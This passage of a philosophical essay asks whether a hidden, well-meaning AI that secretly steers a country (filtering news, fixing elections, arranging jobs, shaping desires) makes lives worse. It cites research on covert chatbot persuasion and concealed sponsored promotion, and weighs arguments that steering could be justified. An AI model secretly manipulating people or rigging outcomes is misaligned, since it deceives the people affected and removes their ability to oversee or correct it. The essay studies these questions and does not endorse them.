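More may come out, since prosecutors were reviewing evidence against former officers in August 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026). But the inquiry's chair retires in 2027, and Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance reports that the government has not appointed anyone to lead the inquiry's remaining stages.

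The quotation marks around "victims" are in the original police report. A hedonist might think they are appropriate for a woman whose relationship was happy and ended gently, and who never learns the truth, but Nagel would consider her a victim. Her own opinion would be the most relevant, but nobody can ask for it without telling her what happened.

Another problem is that none of the deceivers was trying to make the people they deceived happier. Kennedy wanted intelligence, Soracchi says he wanted solace after his mother's death, the Stasi wanted control, and the Zurich researchers wanted data. Most people are delighted to learn that their friends lied to them for weeks to arrange a surprise party, so a hidden arrangement isn't enough to produce the reaction that Wilson and McLean had. They may have been reacting largely to what the deception revealed about how Kennedy and Soracchi saw them.

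## Whether the intuition carries over to a life steered by a hidden AI

The undercover officers, the Stasi and the Zurich researchers arranged parts of other people's lives for their own purposes. The AI in the steered country arranges news, elections, jobs and introductions without using anybody, and people are more satisfied with their lives as a result. If the residents' lives are nevertheless worse than they seem, the reason can't be that somebody despised or exploited them. The people who run Nozick's machine also mean well, so it is a better comparison in this respect, but it differs from the steered country in most other ways.

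### What steering leaves intact

| Feature | Experience machine | Steered country |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | None, in the usual version | Everyone a resident knows |
| Real effects on the world | None | Many, though the AI settles some of them in advance |
| True everyday beliefs | Few | Most |
| True beliefs about who governs | None | None |
| Consent | The user agrees, then forgets | Nobody agreed |
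| Exit | Every two years in the 1974 version, never in the 1989 one | Never, because nobody knows there is anything to leave |
| Gain in pleasure | As large as the user likes | From 6.5 to 8 out of 10, on average |
| Whose life changes | Only people who plug in | Everyone's, including children and people who would have refused |

People who refuse the machine would still have much of what they want to protect if a hidden AI steered their lives. Weijers's 2018 survey suggested that many refusers mainly want to keep the people they know, and some of the others may want familiar places. The steered country still has all those people and places. Someone who refuses the machine to stay with her sister doesn't have that reason to object to steering, so we can't count her refusal against it.

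The AI interferes with relationships a little by deciding who meets whom, but this doesn't make them false. A marriage can be real even if a friend secretly arranged for the couple to sit together at a dinner. Kate Wilson's relationship was false because the man she loved was playing a part, and the husbands and wives in the steered country aren't doing that. This argument would no longer hold if the AI also supplied their conversation.

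The residents lose a true belief about who holds power, and they lose some of their authorship, the extent to which their own choices explain how their lives go. Nozick's complaint that his machines live our lives for us fits the loss of authorship quite well. Steering is worse than the experience machine in terms of consent, because a person who plugs in has at least decided to, even if she then forgets.

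Steering also offers far less extra pleasure (*p* in the earlier model) than a lifetime of bliss, and takes away far less reality (*r*). So a person could refuse the machine and accept steering, because steering leaves her nearly everything she cares about. Another person could accept the bliss but think that 1.5 points on a satisfaction scale is too little to justify giving up self-government. Of the views discussed so far, only mental-state theories settle both cases.

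### Alone and wrong

Carlsmith points out that most descriptions of the machine leave two important things unclear: whether you are alone in it, and how wrong you are.

Carlsmith thinks that living in a simulation with real friends and real discoveries is very different from being alone and deluded, and that it doesn't much matter whether a world is made of atoms or bits. You are alone if none of the people you meet is conscious. He imagines them as the simulated equivalent of cardboard cut-outs, which disappear when you look away and which the machine makes you find convincing. You can be in a simulation without being deluded, because your belief that there is milk in the fridge might be true of the simulated milk. So the deluded people he imagines are wrong even about the simulated world, like the physicist whose data the machine made up.

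By this standard the steered residents are doing well. They aren't alone at all, and they are wrong about one big thing, who governs them, whose importance varies from person to person. Carlsmith is worried about false beliefs at the centre of what he calls reality-oriented activities, in which a person is trying to find out or change how things really are, rather than trivial errors like miscounting the socks in a drawer. The truth about who governs may matter very little to a resident who grows vegetables and ignores politics.

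It matters more to someone like the activist in another of Carlsmith's examples. She lives in a machine and campaigns for policies that seem righteous but would be disastrous even for the simulated society. Her strategies are so naive that the machine has to work hard to make them appear to succeed. Her victories change nothing, and her allies don't exist. The machine even makes her enjoy the dull conversation at her victory parties.

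If an activist in the steered country campaigned for a children's hospital, her allies would be real, and the hospital would open and treat real patients. But it would open because the AI had already chosen a candidate who would pay for it. She would be right about nearly everything except her own part in it. Unlike the user of Nozick's result machine, who would get the hospital without working for it, she would do all of the work, but the hospital would have opened anyway.

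Ordinary campaigners overestimate their influence too. A seat can change hands because of a scandal they had nothing to do with, and we don't usually say that their mistake ruins their lives. So the steered activist's loss is partly familiar. But an ordinary campaigner can discover that leaflets don't work and do something more useful, whereas the AI would have to keep the steered activist from discovering this. A campaigner on the other side is worse off still. She might spend twenty years rewriting her speeches after defeats they didn't cause, and no one could tell this from an average satisfaction of 8.

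### Rules, filters, outcomes and desires

An AI could steer people by setting stable background rules, filtering the information they receive, arranging outcomes, or shaping their desires. Some of these seem worse than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggests a way to compare them in his essay *Free to Optimize*.

Suppose an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts. It is aiming for at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. It looks as if you earned 99.975% of the money. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, you would have had $1,000,000 even if you had stayed in bed. Compare an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 and then leaves you alone:

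| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, your total is the same whatever you earn, while with the flat gift it rises by a dollar for every dollar you earn. If you earn $999,750, the flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, but it interferes less with your control over the total.

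As a commenter on the essay notes, this depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. If it would have handed over $250 whatever you did, your own work explains almost everything. Two people could have identical histories but different amounts of control, and neither could tell by looking back. This makes the loss rather abstract. If you worked hard and got almost exactly what your work would have brought you anyway, it isn't obvious that you lost much by having an AI ready to help.

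Yudkowsky favours help in the form of background rules. He compares them to legal precedent, which he says is meant to make the law predictable enough for people to plan their own futures. He would like a world with improved rules that people can understand and use, and no "meddling gods" beyond that. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictures a beneficial superintelligence setting up such a world and then "fading into the background".

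If a hidden AI had got a sensible pension law through parliament twenty years ago and then stopped, the residents would have lost very little. They could learn the law, plan around it and repeal it. They would be wrong about who wrote it, but few people know who drafted their pension law. Yudkowsky still wouldn't approve of the secrecy, because he thinks we are entitled to the preference "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". Better rules might also be too complicated for people to follow, and living under them would then be more like living under a ruler.

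**Filtering information** is worse, because people can't plan around something they can't see. They still make up their own minds, but the AI may have removed the facts that would have corrected a mistake. Newspaper editors also choose what to include, but their readers can turn to rival papers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes how a chatbot can favour one side by adding caveats only to the other side's claims, or by examining those claims more harshly. Users often can't spot this in a single answer, because they would have to compare it with the answer to a matching question about the other side.

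Experiments suggest that current AI can change people's political views through conversation, but that most of the effect wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that text conversations with AI lasting about 14 minutes moved people's agreement with a policy by 12.9 points out of 100, of which 1.9 remained five to ten months later. Human persuaders, including champion debaters, moved it by 7.3 points, and almost none of their effect lasted that long. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), reports two experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8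 and 19.7 percentage points, although the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers paid participants, and getting anyone's attention for 14 minutes is harder elsewhere, though the covert Reddit experiment, whose tactics *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines, did take place on a real forum. One conversation wouldn't steer somebody for twenty years, but an AI that also chose their news could try to persuade them every day.

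**Arranging outcomes** resembles the top-up. The residents vote, but if they had voted differently, the AI would have found another way to get its candidate in. Fixing the election is the most scandalous thing the AI does, but it may not be each resident's greatest loss. One vote almost never decides a national election, so each voter had very little control anyway. The AI takes away the control that voters have together. Its choice of who hears about a job affects a single person's life a great deal, though hardly anyone would find it as scandalous. The premiums that people paid to keep control in the economic experiments also concerned their own projects and quiz answers, so they apply more to the job than to the election.

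**Shaping desires** lets the AI decide what people will choose. It still looks harmless by Yudkowsky's test, because people get what they choose and would have got something else if they had chosen differently. The AI could raise satisfaction to 8 just by making people want less.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report something like this on a small scale. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly set up to change their ratings. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Participants found this chatbot and a neutral one equally likable and convincing, so the researchers conclude that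 they didn't notice the attempt. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them. The shifts could also have another cause, because low ratings tend to rise and high ratings tend to fall when people are asked again, but Teng and colleagues say their further checks ruled this out.

Shaping desires still seems the worst of the four when the interventions are of similar size. A resident who discovered that the AI had filtered her news could judge it by her own standards. If the AI had shaped those standards, it would be partly responsible for her approval, and switching it off wouldn't restore her old values. But all desires come from somewhere, including parents and advertising, and making a whole country like vegetables would be less serious than secretly ending one person's career. In the steered country as described, the AI filters news and arranges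 outcomes, though twenty years of selected news would surely also change what people want.

### Secret influence for good ends

Researchers have asked the public about hidden influence meant to help people. Reisch and Sunstein (2016), in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five European countries and 2,000 in the United Kingdom. They asked about a law requiring cinemas to show subliminal advertisements to discourage smoking and overeating, and about another requiring cinemas to show ordinary public education messages with the same aim.

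| Country | Approve of open messages | Approve of subliminal messages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 77% | 54% | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 49% | 18 |
| France | 66% | 40% | 26 |
| Germany | 63% | 42% | 21 |
| Hungary | 40% | 37% | 3 |
| Denmark | 35% | 25% | 10 |

The place and the purpose are the same, so the last column roughly shows how much approval a government loses by hiding the message. The average loss is a substantial 17 points, but if hardly anyone approved only of the hidden version, about seven in ten supporters of the open messages didn't mind the government hiding them.

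Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, asked the same questions in eight more countries. Majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved of the subliminal advertisements, while Canada, Japan and Russia were closer to the European pattern. The researchers hadn't expected this and couldn't explain it. They suggest that where only a minority approves, the size of that minority, often more than 40%, may be the upper limit on how many people will accept a violation of autonomy for a good cause. But approval might be higher for a cause more urgent than overeating, and would probably be lower for something more intrusive than a subliminal advertisement in a cinema.

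The steered country is much more intrusive than the advertisements. The advertisements are also less secret than they sound, because a law requires them, and anyone could read about that law, complain and vote against the government that passed it. The respondents approved a public policy of sending hidden messages, whereas in the steered country the policy itself is hidden.

They were also judging governments, not AIs. In a survey of Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019), in *Trusting nudges?*, found that people who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges. People might trust an AI more than a government. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project in which 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more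 than elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives do. But those people were thinking of an AI they knew about, and trusting it doesn't commit them to letting an AI secretly steer their lives.

Politics may also be where people least expect hidden influence. The psychologist Magda Osman asked people how far various behaviours were under conscious control and how far others influenced them through the unconscious. People rated conscious control higher in political settings and lower in therapy. If the residents of the steered country are similar, they would be slow to suspect the AI and probably more shocked if they found out.

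### Learning about it after twenty years

We can reverse the question about steering, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. Suppose you see conclusive proof that an AI has steered your country for twenty years. You can leave it on or switch it off. If you switch it off, your own satisfaction, like the average, will drift back from 8 to 6.5. Either way, you will forget the proof and the choice. Would you switch it off?

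Nobody seems to have asked survey respondents this question or one close to it. Asking it would avoid several problems with the earlier surveys. You keep your family and friends either way, so Basil Smith's objection about lost relationships doesn't apply. You don't have to guess what life outside is like, because you already live there. You don't have to worry about tanks, electrodes or surviving the transition. And since switching the AI off means losing 1.5 points, choosing to do so doesn't have the freebie problem.

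Status quo bias could favour either choice here. The residents are used to the happier life they have under the AI, which favours keeping it on. If that were their only attachment, switching it off would be strong evidence that a resident values what she gains. But they are also used to believing that they live in a self-governing country, and switching the AI off would make that belief true. Some might therefore do it because they want things to be as they had always thought.

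People's answers may also reflect things other than their views about well-being. They may not believe that a powerful AI would stay kind, even if the question says so. They may be angry about the rigged elections, which is a reason to end the steering but not to think that their own lives have gone badly. They would also be choosing for everyone. A hedonist might leave the AI on for her neighbours' sake, and a committed democrat might switch it off while admitting that nearly everybody would be worse off. To find out about well-being, it would be better to adapt the test that Weijers and Nicholls propose and have people rate two strangers' lives from 1 to 10. One stranger lives in a steered country and has a satisfaction score of 8, and the other lives in a free country and has a score of 6.5. Raising the free stranger's score in steps would show how much satisfaction people think authorship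 is worth.

The nearest thing to a behavioural test is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an ebook to receive from a catalogue with a fifth of its titles randomly marked as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61% of people picked one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked those books higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 41% picked one, and fewer than 15% noticed any bias.

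Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and about 35% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. This probably understates the reaction, because many of them had picked a book the chatbot hadn't promoted. If people with sponsored books were at first as likely as others to keep them, and only they reacted to the news, then nearly one in four of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up after ordinary promotion, and about one in three after concealed promotion.

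A hedonist can easily explain that. The chatbot's praise had been a reason to expect a good book, and the praise turned out to be worthless. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, whereas the AI in the steered country picks things that make people happier. Most people still kept the book the chatbot had steered them to. But they could do that without wanting the chatbot to keep steering them, just as a resident could keep the husband and the job that the AI found for her and still switch it off.

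### From "worse" to "condemned"

Even if steering makes the residents' lives worse in one respect, their lives could still be better overall, and it could be right to leave the AI running.

A critic of the steering could cite Weijers's students, nearly half of whom preferred a real life for Boris to a vastly more enjoyable one in a machine. The gain from steering is much smaller, at 1.5 points on a satisfaction scale. She could also argue that the value of an achievement depends partly on who brought it about. The activist wanted to be the reason the hospital opened, and a politician wants to have won, so an AI that decides these outcomes in advance takes away much of what they were working for. But the students were comparing reality with a machine, in which Boris would have lost far more than the steered residents have.

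A better argument is that 8 should be compared with the satisfaction the AI could have achieved by helping openly, not with 6.5. If openly offering the country better laws and advice would have raised satisfaction to 7.7, the secrecy added only 0.3 points. Even a small loss of authorship might outweigh that. This argument requires only a weak preference for reality, which is the kind the surveys support best. It fails if people would have rejected open help, because the alternative is then 6.5. But in that case the AI has imposed something on people that they would have turned down.

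The research on deceived people suggests a milder view: lost authorship counts against steering, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Kneer and Haybron's participants rated the man's life only a little lower because his friends were false. The steered residents have real friends, so if people judge them in the same way, the reduction should be even smaller.

How large a gain is enough may depend on who receives it. The ratings that Bronsteen and colleagues collected suggest that extra happiness matters most to people who have little of it. A country's average happiness of 6.5 could mean that everyone is at 6.5, or that 30% of people are at 3 and 70% are at 8. If the AI raises everyone to 8, the average gain is 1.5 either way. But in the unequal country it lifts 30% of people out of misery, which seems worth a good deal of lost authorship. The other 70% become no happier and lose authorship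 for other people's benefit, much as taxpayers give up money, but without knowing it. In the equal country everyone becomes a bit more comfortable, and it is much less clear that this is worth the lost authorship.

A sceptic could say that these intuitions are too unstable to support either verdict. Answers about the machine changed a great deal with the wording, and approval of the subliminal advertisements varied widely between countries. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser describe experiments by Davidai and Shafir in which people preferred policies that educate them to policies that work without their thinking about it when they judged the two together, but supported both about equally when they judged each separately. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports a similar shift. People most often named research and therapy when asked in general where manipulation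 without awareness happens, but named media and marketing when they thought of their own lives.

The sceptic has a stronger case here than with the machine. Rowland's survey showed which way most people lean when a real life and a machine life are equally happy, but no survey has done the same for steering. Still, being unsure how much authorship matters isn't a reason to count it as zero. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that steering harms each resident by the equivalent of 3 points should subtract 0.6 from the gain of 1.5. Steering still looks worthwhile with a gain of 0.9, but if open help could have achieved most of the original gain, subtracting 0.6 is enough to make open help the better choice.

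### One arrangement for everybody

People disagree about the experience machine, but this hardly matters because each person can choose whether to plug in. Carlsmith has a friend who would happily enter one if the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith is glad at the thought of his friend having the chance. He also thinks we should give a lot of weight to someone's commitment to staying in contact with reality when deciding how to treat them.

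An AI that steers a whole country could filter the news only for people who wouldn't mind, but it can't steer an election only for them, because an election has one result for everybody. If 55% of residents would accept the steering and 45% would not, that majority doesn't obviously justify steering everyone. Majorities impose taxes on minorities all the time, but those minorities can argue, organise and try again at the next election, whereas the AI ensures that residents never get to vote on its steering.

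The 45% don't settle the matter either. Switching the AI off would take 1.5 points from people who would rather have kept them, for the sake of something they care less about. Either way, some people live under an arrangement they would have rejected. Telling everyone and letting them decide together seems fairest, but the AI would then no longer be hidden.

The AI could try to predict what the residents would say. But answers to questions like this change with the wording, so the AI would have to choose a wording. After twenty years, the answers would be poor evidence anyway. If 80% of residents would vote to keep the AI, that might be because it has served them well, or because it has chosen everything they have read about politics since school.
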